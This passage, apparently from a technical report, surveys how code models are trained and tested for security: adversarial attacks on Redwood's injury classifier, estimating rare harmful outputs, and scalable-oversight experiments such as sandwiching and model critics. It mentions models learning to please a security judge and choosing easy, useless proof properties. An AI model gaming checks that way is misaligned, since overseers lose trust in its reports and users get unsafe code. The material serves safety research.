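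Ding and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure. They adjust each detector until it flags at most 0.5% of secure functions, then measure the share of vulnerable functions it misses. StarCoder2 missed 90% of them. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so that result is a poor guide to current detectors, but the measure is still useful.

Researchers still test on more balanced data. *VulReaD* (2026) removes some of the secure functions in PrimeVul, where they outnumber the vulnerable ones by about 33 to 1. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses only the pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Pairs are a good test of whether a detector recognizes a repair, but precision on them does not predict precision on ordinary code.

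A detector becomes less useful for training as the model improves. At the start, perhaps 40% of the answers to vulnerability-inducing prompts are vulnerable, and about half of the alarms from Wu and colleagues' judge are correct. When only 1% are vulnerable, removing every remaining flaw would raise the average security reward by just 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 2. If a change of style lowered the false-positive rate from 56% to 50%, the average would rise by about 0.12, more than 20 times as much. Training at that stage would mostly teach the model to write code that the judge scores highly.

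## Finding rare failures on purpose and training against them

Sampling dangerous tasks more often helps most when a failure that is rare overall is common on those tasks. A code model might leave an injection flaw in 1 of 20,000 functions but in 1 of 25 login pages. ProSec's synthesised tasks and SecCoderX's prompts work on this principle. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the current model fails, and developers add those inputs to the training data. The model fails far more often on these inputs than in real use, so estimating the real failure rate requires correcting for how the inputs were chosen.

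### Importance sampling

The usual correction is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of request x in real use and q(x) its probability in the developer's sample. F(x) is 1 if the model fails on the request and 0 if it does not:

```text
failure rate = E_{x∼p}[ F(x) ] = E_{x∼q}[ (p(x) / q(x)) · F(x) ]
```

E is an average over requests drawn from p or q. Each sampled failure gets a weight of p/q, so a request that the developer made 500 times as common as in real use counts 1/500 as much.

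In an invented example, login pages make up 0.1% of real requests, and the developer draws 1,000 requests, half of them for login pages.

| Request | Share in real use | Share in sample | Weight | Model's failure rate | Expected failures in sample | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 4% | 20 | 0.004% |
| Anything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0.001% | 0.005 | 0.001% |

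The contributions add up to 0.005%, or 1 failure in 20,000 requests. Finding 20 failures by sampling from real use would take about 400,000 requests instead of 1,000.

The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. In 199 of 200 such samples, no ordinary request fails, and the estimate is around 0.004%, a fifth too low. In the remaining one, a single ordinary failure with weight 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.2%, 40 times too high. Importance sampling works well only if q makes every important kind of failure more common.

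The developer can leave the weights out during training, since they would cancel the extra emphasis on dangerous tasks. In this example, 14% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a failure, compared with 0.04% if the mix of tasks matched real use.

### Redwood's injury classifier

An early attempt to reach a very low failure rate through adversarial training used stories instead of programs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a system that added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt. The new sentence was not supposed to describe anyone being injured. They chose injuries arbitrarily, because they wanted a task simple enough that they could try to reach a level of reliability that machine-learning researchers rarely study.

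A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier scored each one for the probability of an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 excerpts with continuations that contractors had labelled. Then they attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, aiming for injuries that the classifier scored as safe.
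- GPT-3 paraphrased these, which produced another 12,514 examples, not all of them injurious.
- Contractors rewrote injurious examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave 4,904 more.

After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on the examples collected so far, replacing some of the ordinary data to keep the total the same.

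They tested the classifiers on 100,033 randomly drawn continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first classifier, which was trained without adversarial examples, missed two of the continuations with an injury, and the last classifier also missed two.

Those counts must be corrected before they can be used to estimate how often the whole system fails. The system generates continuations until the classifier accepts one, so if the classifier accepts only 1% of the continuations for a violent excerpt, the system needs about 100 tries on average. Random test data contain few accepted continuations for that excerpt, although in use it yields as many outputs as any other. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each excerpt by 1 divided by its acceptance rate, much as importance sampling does. The estimated failure rate was 0.003% with the first classifier (95% interval 0 to 0.007%)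 and 0.002% with the last (0 to 0.006%), compared with 2.4% without any filter. The researchers thought the true uncertainty was probably larger than these intervals suggest.

Nearly all of this improvement came from the strict threshold, not from adversarial training. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers hardly noticed any loss of quality because the story model could easily propose another sentence. A coding agent that has spent an hour on a feature can't replace its work as easily.

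Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the project, reports that the average time to find a successful attack rose from 13 minutes before the training to 26 minutes after it. The post also describes how the filter favoured author's notes, in which the supposed writer chats to the readers. These are the least violent kind of text in fan fiction but, like an empty `find_user`, they aren't useful.

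Four months after the paper, Ziegler (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, judged the project much more harshly. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random samples nor eliminated blatant failures. A colleague took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by some unrelated text about patrol boats. The classifier assigned it a 0.1% probability of containing an injury. Ziegler also regretted the positive tone of the team's first announcement.

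By his account, the contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had died the day before. Training on these did little against obvious injuries. People who attack a code model for a bounty would probably also submit many minor flaws, such as login pages that reveal usernames, unless the bounty depended on severity.

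The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could reuse a trick that worked. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. He suggested collecting attacks in many small rounds and training the classifier again after each one.

Another problem was that the classifier sometimes failed because it didn't understand the story. Ziegler wanted later experiments to use catastrophes that take skill to cause, so a model can avoid them by not causing them. Deliberately sabotaging a program is one example. Most SQL injection flaws, however, are accidents, like the classifier's mistakes, and a more capable model may avoid some of them without adversarial training.

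### Estimating rates too low to observe

Redwood's estimates relied on two missed injuries, which was near the limit of what 100,000 labelled examples could measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate much lower rates. They used small models of one to four layers so that they could find the true rates by brute force.

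The researchers ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples of each of eight types of random input, such as a jumble of Python fragments ending in a colon. They then picked 256 tokens, each of which the model would rank first as the next token on between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

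Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one measures how much each possible input token raises the target token's score, samples the tokens that raise it more often, and repeats this several times. It treats each position separately, so it can miss a failure that needs a particular combination of tokens. The other method takes a random walk through the possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score. Both then weight each sampled input by p/q, its original probability divided by its probability under the method's sampling. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

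The other two methods do not search for an input that causes the target output. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and it was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its internal activations just before it chooses a token.
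2. Split each set of activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial cases.
4. Count the share of these cases in which the target token wins.

QLD can detect a rare coincidence without observing it. If two conditions each occur once in 10,000 inputs and are independent, they occur together once in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs may include each condition but almost certainly won't include both in the same input. If the conditions aren't independent, the estimate can be badly wrong.

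Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where zero is perfect. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits a safety test because underestimating a risk is the more dangerous error. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD, and both beat ordinary sampling.

This ranking depended on rescaling the estimates. The search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, for which the penalty is infinite, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. A developer with a real model would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without rescaling in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a penalty that stays finite at zero, and QLD became the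 strongest of the older methods.

They also introduced a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, varies them slightly, and repeats. If a tenth pass each of seven steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million. The new method's estimates were usually closer to the true probability than QLD's, but QLD did better when the scoring mainly penalized underestimates, because it tends to overestimate. Both studies used the same tiny models and predicted only single tokens, so their results don't show how well these methods would work on a vulnerability spread over many lines.

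A developer could also train the model to lower such an estimate. Wu and Hilton point out that for the search methods this amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate falls only as the model stops failing on the inputs found. QLD would allow a different kind of training that does not require a failing input, though Wu and Hilton did not try it.

### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model behaves badly when it answers that request once. A small test may contain no bad answers, but some of its requests will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest values indicate how high the probability is likely to be for the worst request in a larger set.

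The method measures this probability p for each request in the test and converts it to a score. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between them and the share of requests that score at least as high:

```text
ψ = −ln(−ln p)

ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b
```

Here 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ, and a and b are the fitted constants. Extending the line to n = 100,000 gives the score that only 1 request in 100,000 should reach. On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose 1 in 100 requests has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000:

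| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 single attempts could thus learn that a larger deployment would probably include a request that fails about once in 60 tries.

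Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for help in making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Errors could still be large, with an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts also depend on the ten highest values in the test, so a different sample of requests can change the forecast considerably.

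For code, a developer could take many unfinished database functions and measure the model's probability of writing the quotation mark that begins a query with user input pasted into it. This requires no repeated sampling, but it measures only one way to make the mistake. The forecast also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as later requests. That assumption fails if attackers change their requests in response to the model or users start to build a new kind of application.

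### Measuring a security fine-tune

Two methods from 2026 estimate how often a model fails when it answers the same request repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how little a single answer reveals. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests without any trick to get around its safety training. When the model gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

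To estimate such rates with fewer attempts, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method, importance sampling applied to answers instead of requests, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Harmless-looking changes to a request's wording shifted some rates by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one request is a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers in use.

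*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies similar ideas to code. In its main example, a model must write code that compares two secret tokens. The safe answer calls `hmac.compare_digest`, which takes the same time wherever the tokens differ. A plain `expected == supplied` can finish sooner when an early character is wrong, so an attacker who measures the time may learn something about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write the safe version. The original and fine-tuned models each typically had no failures in 2,000 attempts, so the researchers could not tell from this test whether the fine-tuning had helped.

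ALE makes the failure common by reversing what fine-tuning did:

```text
log P_α(token) = log P_base(token) + α · [ log P_base(token) − log P_tuned(token) ] − log Z
```

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and positive values move further in the unsafe direction. Suppose the original model begins the unsafe answer 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.1%. At α = 1 the rate is about 9%, and at α = 2 it is about 51%.

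The method first scans for a value of α at which failures should be frequent but the rate has not started to level off. This scan takes little compute and does not check answers for failures. At α = 4.5 in the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. ALE then uses the token probabilities of those 124 answers to estimate how fast the rate falls as α decreases. If the logarithm of the rate fell by 1.7 per step (an invented figure), the fine-tuned model, 5.5 steps away, would fail at a rate of 0.12 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 100,000. The same answers also give an importance-sampling estimate.

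Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. About 1,000 checked answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. Developers could use ALE to check whether another round of security training had made a particular failure rarer, which they cannot learn from a perfect score on a small benchmark. They would need the model's token probabilities from before and after training, so outsiders could not test a closed model this way.

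### Training on the worst cases

Once a search has found severe failures, developers also need an objective that gives them enough weight. One candidate is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases:

```text
CVaR_α = mean of the largest α · N losses out of N
```

This α is a fraction of cases and has nothing to do with the one in ALE. Suppose ten programs from a model cause the following losses:

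```text
0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 8, 90

mean       = 100 / 10     = 10

CVaR_20%   = (90 + 8) / 2 = 49

CVaR_10%   = 90 / 1       = 90
```

If a second model's ten programs each caused a loss of 10, its mean loss would be the same, but its CVaR would be 10 at either level. A developer who minimised the mean would have no preference between the two models, while one who minimised CVaR would prefer the second.

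The security-training experiments described so far all optimise an average reward, so there is no direct evidence of how CVaR would affect a code model. In principle, CVaR training could sample a large batch of programs, rank them by estimated harm, and learn only from the worst tenth. The losses would have to reflect severity, and GRPO-style division by the group's standard deviation could cancel part of the effect.

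CVaR also adds little when a failure is much rarer than the chosen fraction α. If 1 program in 10,000 causes a loss of 10,000 and the rest cause none, the mean loss is 1 and the CVaR of the worst 1% is 100. Halving the failure rate halves both, so the CVaR objective is just the mean loss multiplied by 100. To emphasise the failure, the developer would have to set α to around 1 in 10,000, and each update would then need tens of thousands of rollouts. CVaR is therefore more useful after the developer has made failures common by choosing dangerous tasks.

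### The failures nobody searched for

A search can miss failures it wasn't designed to find. In the invented login-page example, suppose the model also has an unsuspected flaw that makes it fail on 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. The true overall failure rate is then about 0.1%. But the developer draws only 500 ordinary requests, and there is a 61% chance that none of them fails. If none does, the estimate would still be 0.004%, which is 26 times too low. Training would also look successful, because the failures on login pages would disappear.

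The experiments give this objection some support. Redwood's classifier became harder to fool with the attacks it had trained on but still missed blatant injuries. ALE's importance-sampling estimates were accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but some estimates for whole functions were far off because the altered model did not always reproduce every form of the failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in maths problems built from templates. Failures clustered at a few values of certain numbers, while names and places made no difference, so a tester who varied only the names could produce thousands of problems and miss the cluster.

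One reply is to broaden the search by using several attackers with different methods, rewarding them for severity and novelty, and retraining after every small batch. Training can also transfer to failures outside the search, as SecureVibe's did to some types of flaw absent from its training. A broader search lowers the risk from unknown failures, but nobody can say by how much, because those failures haven't been counted.

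Methods like QLD are a partial answer, since they can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. The probability of any particular output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. But the developer must define the failure first, and no current method can estimate the rate of a kind of vulnerability that nobody has described.

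No published study appears to have trained a code model and shown that its overall rate of severe failures is near zero. Reichherzer and colleagues came closest, estimating rates of about 1 in 100,000 after security fine-tuning, but each rate applies to a particular prompt and a particular failure. Redwood's rate of 2 or 3 in 100,000 covered a wide range of random inputs, but it was for injuries in stories and had wide error bars.

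### Ruling out whole classes of flaw

A stronger reply to the objection is to stop relying on the model to avoid some kinds of flaw. If the language, the library or a proof checker rejects every program with a given flaw, a search doesn't need to find the input that provokes it.

SQL injection is a good candidate. A project can require all database access to go through a function like this one:

```python
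from typing import LiteralString

def run_query(db, sql: LiteralString, values: tuple):
    cur = db.cursor()
    cur.execute(sql, values)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

`LiteralString` means the query text must come from the program's source code. A type checker, which examines a program without running it, accepts `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s"` with the name passed separately. If the model pastes `name` into the query, the checker reports an error because the combined text is no longer fixed in the source. The check doesn't depend on particular attack inputs, so it rejects code that would be open to UNION attacks or inputs nobody has thought of, as well as `' OR '1'='1`.

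Memory-safe languages reduce the harm from another class of mistake. A C program can write past the end of its reserved memory, which may let an attacker take control of it. In Python, Java or ordinary Rust, the same mistake normally stops the program or raises an error. An attacker may still crash a service this way, but that is usually less serious than taking it over. A developer can eliminate many severe failures by having the model write Rust instead of training it to write flawless C.

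Formal proof covers the widest range of inputs. Someone states a property that the program must have, such as that a file reader never opens a file outside a given directory, and the model writes the program together with a proof. A small checker checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The directory rule can be defined formally, and trying to prove it would have exposed the path check that confused `/data-private` with `/data`. Ziegler and colleagues could not use formal verification because an injury in a story has no formal definition.

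These methods also avoid the 3/n bound on what n tests without a failure can show, because a sound checker covers all inputs. Training then has an easier goal, because the checker rejects unsafe code before it reaches a user. If the model fails the type check in 1 of 20 attempts, the developer has to retry those attempts, but they don't introduce a vulnerability.

Each guarantee has gaps, and a model trained to pass functional tests may use them. A program can call `db.cursor()` directly and bypass `run_query`, so the project needs another rule that forbids this. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as `unsafe`, where some of its protections do not apply. The compiler itself may have bugs, as in the Vyper task in SusVibes. A proof is useful only if the property it establishes is useful, and a model that writes both could choose a property that is easy to prove but useless.

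A web framework can prevent some permission flaws by refusing every request unless the code names a permission. This keeps the programmer or the model from forgetting the check, but the model can still name the wrong permission. To catch that mistake, developers still depend on training, testing and someone who knows which users should have access.

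## Supervising a model that may know more about security than its reviewers

Every method of security training relies at some point on specialists. They write an analyser's rules, design the attacks in a test suite, and repair the flaws that others collect as training pairs. If a code model became better at security than these specialists, they could no longer reliably correct it and might not notice when it was wrong. A few months before the 2021 discussion of Copilot, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had suggested a way to study that situation with the models of the time. The proposal to train code models for security used her term, "narrowly superhuman".

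### Ability that does not show by default

Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and treatments, so it could probably have given better advice than strangers on a web forum. But when asked about an illness, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

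*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) made the idea more precise. A model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few good examples in the prompt, can make it do the task well. A capable model is misaligned on that task if it does poorly when simply asked, whether or not it has bad intentions. By this definition, a code model is misaligned if it pastes the name into the query by default but uses a placeholder when told to think about attackers.

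One reader of Cotra's argument doubted that a model always has the relevant knowledge to draw out. A model might have absorbed good and bad medical advice without any internal way to tell them apart, and its trainers would then need an outside source of truth. For code, the SecPI experiments suggest that the model already has at least some of the ability, since QwQ 32B made about three fifths of its gain on CWEval when it learned only from its own security reasoning.

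Cotra limited her proposal to tasks she called fuzzy, for which nobody can write a simple rule to score the answers. She excluded Go, which AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human, because the rules determine who has won and that signal is enough to train the model. She also thought a project probably didn't count if it could reach superhuman performance without any human feedback or demonstrations. It is difficult to say whether writing secure code is more like giving health advice or playing Go.

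### Sandwiching

Cotra suggested starting with tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, an arrangement she called sandwiching. The less capable group tries to train or steer the model as well as the experts could, and the experts then check the result. In one of her examples, researchers would first use demonstrations and feedback from expert software engineers to train a coding model to solve small puzzles, then try to match that performance using people who cannot program.

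The less capable group would need help, which Cotra expected to come from some mixture of models that explain technical terms, models that justify their answers in simpler language, and ways of splitting a problem among many people. The experts may not help them, and Bowman and colleagues also forbid using written material that experts have already produced. The rule is this strict because the experiment is a rehearsal for a time when no human expert is capable enough to help.

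Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. They hired ten people, five for each of two tasks, and let them question a language model with 52 billion parameters. One task was a set of multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

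| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, participants closed 55% of the gap between their own score and the experts' on the exam questions, and 63% on the reading task. They did this by treating the model's answers as unreliable. Some asked it for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them early on. Others asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and looked for inconsistencies. One participant said the most reliable approach on the reading task was to ask for a quotation from the story and then check it.

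But the participants were overconfident. Their combined votes gave the highest possible confidence, 99%, to answers on 84 exam questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they did not know enough to check it. A programmer without security training could make the same mistake with the path check that accepts `/data-private`, because its comparison looks like the right precaution.

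The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, and multiple-choice questions have an answer key. Bowman and colleagues also left out one participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two did better without help than the model did and so did not count as non-experts. They acknowledged that removing people after seeing their scores can bias the result.

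### An experiment for secure code

No published security-training experiment described so far meets the rule against expert help. REAL's analyser consists of rules that specialists wrote, AuraForge starts from public reports of real vulnerabilities, and even FALCON, in which a model invents the attacks, judges most of them with hand-written rules. These experiments show how well specialists' knowledge can train a model. To learn whether people without that knowledge could supervise one, researchers would need a different experiment, which might go as follows:

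1. Researchers give programmers a test with planted flaws. They recruit those who can build a working web application but find fewer of the flaws than the model does.
2. The participants train one copy of the model by comparing its programs and choosing the safer ones. They may run the programs, question the model, and have a second copy attack the code. They may not use static analysers, the CWE catalogue, or tests and repairs made by specialists.
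3. When they believe the model is secure, they stop and write down how often they expect it to fail.
4. Specialists then train another copy with their own feedback and attack the code that both copies write.

The model was certainly trained on the CWE catalogue, and participants may use any information they can get from it. The experiment tests whether they can separate its good security advice from its bad advice. Choosing participants with a test beforehand avoids having to exclude people later, and asking them to predict the failure rate shows whether they know how well they have done. Any practice should be on a different kind of task, so that participants don't learn from the specialists' verdicts on this one.

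To measure the value of the tools, researchers would also train a third copy on the judgements of non-experts who worked without assistance. They could then calculate how much of the gap the assisted group closed:

```text
gap closed = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)
```

Suppose the joint pass rates are 30% for the copy trained by unassisted non-experts, 42% for the copy trained by assisted non-experts, and 50% for the copy trained by specialists. Assistance then closes 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. Researchers should also list severe failures separately. The participants might learn to prevent every SQL injection, because its effects are easy to see, but overlook most missing permission checks.

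*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a related design that also keeps experts out of the work, with an expert only evaluating how well the final document matches the users' intent. The users are non-experts who may lack the time or software knowledge to say exactly what they want or to check what the model did. This design addresses requirements that users don't state, which the experiment above leaves out. For example, a clinic's manager may know that receptionists should not read psychiatric notes but never think to mention it, and the model can't learn that rule from security knowledge alone.

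A cheaper option would be to give real specialists too little time, as Bowman and colleagues did with the reading task. This would show how well people supervise when they are rushed, which is useful for companies that generate code faster than anyone can read it. It would reveal less about supervising a model that knows about attacks its reviewers have never heard of, because a specialist with five minutes still knows what SQL injection is.

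### Better than which people?

A model could be "better than humans" in at least three senses, which differ greatly in difficulty. It could write fewer vulnerabilities than the average developer, than a security specialist working at normal speed, or than a specialist with unlimited time to read the whole project, attack each function and ask colleagues. Another reader of Cotra's argument suggested comparing a model with the help people would realistically seek, such as a family doctor rather than the country's best surgeon. For most code, that is the colleague who would otherwise have written or reviewed it.

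Early studies of this question give only partial answers. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan took C and C++ projects in which a programmer had written a vulnerability, and had Copilot complete the code from just before that point. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the later repair about 25% of the time. The human failure rate on these tasks was 100% because the researchers chose places where people had failed, so the comparison favors Copilot. SusVibes has the same limitation.

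Two other studies compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to implement a shopping list in C. The rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher among those with an assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The tasks differed, which may explain the disagreement. Both studies used models of the Codex generation and neither measured a model working alone, so they are poor evidence about the agents of 2026.

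The second result from Perry and colleagues matters more for oversight than the first, because people who feel safer than they are will check less. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines this problem in two studies of human judges who can see the output of an AI system that is usually, but not always, right. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is hard. It also suggests studying the most successful judges and training models to imitate how they work, which might produce better feedback than an average reviewer gives.

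Human reviewers also miss many vulnerabilities when no AI system is involved. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily better, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. The developers were freelancers rather than elite specialists, but they probably resemble the reviewers that many small companies could afford.

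So a model could plausibly beat an ordinary reviewer, and may already do so on some tasks. It is much harder to tell whether any model beats a specialist with unlimited time. Appen's test could not have shown this, because it scored the model against a list of flaws from human experts, and the model would have got no credit for finding a flaw the experts had missed.

In AuraForge, AI-generated tests wrongly rejected far fewer secure solutions than tests written by the software's maintainers. This is a rare case of AI-written work doing better than work by people who knew the software well. The comparison is a little unfair to the maintainers, who wrote their tests to check their own fix, not to judge other people's code. Still, a sandwiching experiment that used their tests as the expert standard would have marked many correct programs as wrong.

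### What an exploit proves

Supervision is easier for flaws like SQL injection than Cotra's health example suggests. A non-expert who could not have thought of `' OR '1'='1` can still see that typing it into `find_user` returns everyone's records. As with the quotations in the reading task, the model supplies something specific that the reviewer can check, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's judgement that the function is unsafe.

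By Cotra's standard, part of security is too much like Go to be an interesting supervision problem, because a program can score every attempt and developers can train on the score without human judgement. FALCON's rewards work this way for the flaws that its rules cover.

But this signal can only show that code is insecure. A game of Go ends with a winner, whereas no finite set of failed attacks shows that the next one will fail too. A reviewer who wants to approve code therefore has to judge whether the search for attacks was thorough, which is harder without security expertise. They may not notice that nobody tried a UNION attack, or that all the attacks came from a logged-out browser.

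What counts as a violation can also depend on the organization using the software. If a test shows that a receptionist can open a patient's file, only the clinic can say whether that is a flaw. The model knows which requests will open the file, but the reviewer knows who should be allowed to open it, so identifying the flaw takes both. These permission flaws are probably the best material for a sandwiching experiment, since they are severe and common and no general rule could score them.

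Sandwiching requires experts who know more than the model, so it stops working once models surpass all of them. Cotra suggested using hindsight instead. People find it hard to pick good stocks, but a year later anyone can see which ones rose, so researchers could use later outcomes to check whether a model trained on human judgement had done as well as it could. Security has similar data, because attackers and researchers keep finding flaws in old code. The vulnerabilities in SusVibes were found this way, after a programmer had accepted the original code. Hindsight is slow, though, and it can make obscure software look safer than it is, because a program that nobody has attacked for ten years looks the same in the records as one that has survived ten years of attacks.

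### Model critics

If reviewers cannot find the flaws, a second model could point them out. The reviewer then only needs to judge whether a reported flaw is real, which is usually easier than finding it. Bowman and colleagues list several techniques of this kind. In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. Other methods use human feedback to train a critic, whose criticisms then help people give feedback on the main model.

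*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into that code and described them as if they had discovered them, so the researchers knew which bugs the critic should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human contractors 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors.

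CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But most of the bugs were ordinary programming mistakes, not security flaws. Human judgements about which criticism is better are also fallible, since a reviewer may prefer a confident description of a minor problem to a brief, correct remark about a missing permission check.

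Later systems could support their criticisms with evidence by running the code. In August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four fifths of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, found an exploitable memory error in the widely used database SQLite before the error reached an official release. In August 2025, Google announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

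These systems found flaws that skilled maintainers had overlooked. That is good evidence that AI systems can add to what human reviewers catch, but it doesn't show that they catch more overall. Nobody knows how many flaws were in the code Big Sleep examined, so the 20 it found could be nearly all of them or only a small part. DARPA's competition used a known number of planted flaws, so the share found can be calculated. That makes its result more useful for judging a detector, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

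### Does finding flaws teach a model to avoid them?

A system that is very good at finding vulnerabilities may still provide a poor training reward. A search succeeds if it finds one vulnerability anywhere in a large project, but a reward system has to judge every program it is given, and code whose flaws it misses gets the same reward as secure code.

More searching narrows the difference, as it did when GPT-5.4 attacked its own programs in the FALCON experiments. If attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of exposing a particular flaw, ten attempts would find it 40% of the time and 60 would find it 95% of the time. But one model's attempts are not independent, and extra attempts do not help if the model never produces the attack that would expose the flaw.

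This is a particular danger when the same model writes the code and attacks it. A model that missed `/data-private` while writing the path check may miss it again when looking for ways around the check. Using a different model as the attacker should help, and so should giving the attacker information the writer lacked, such as past flaws in similar software. Neither removes mistakes that all current models share because they learned from much the same code.

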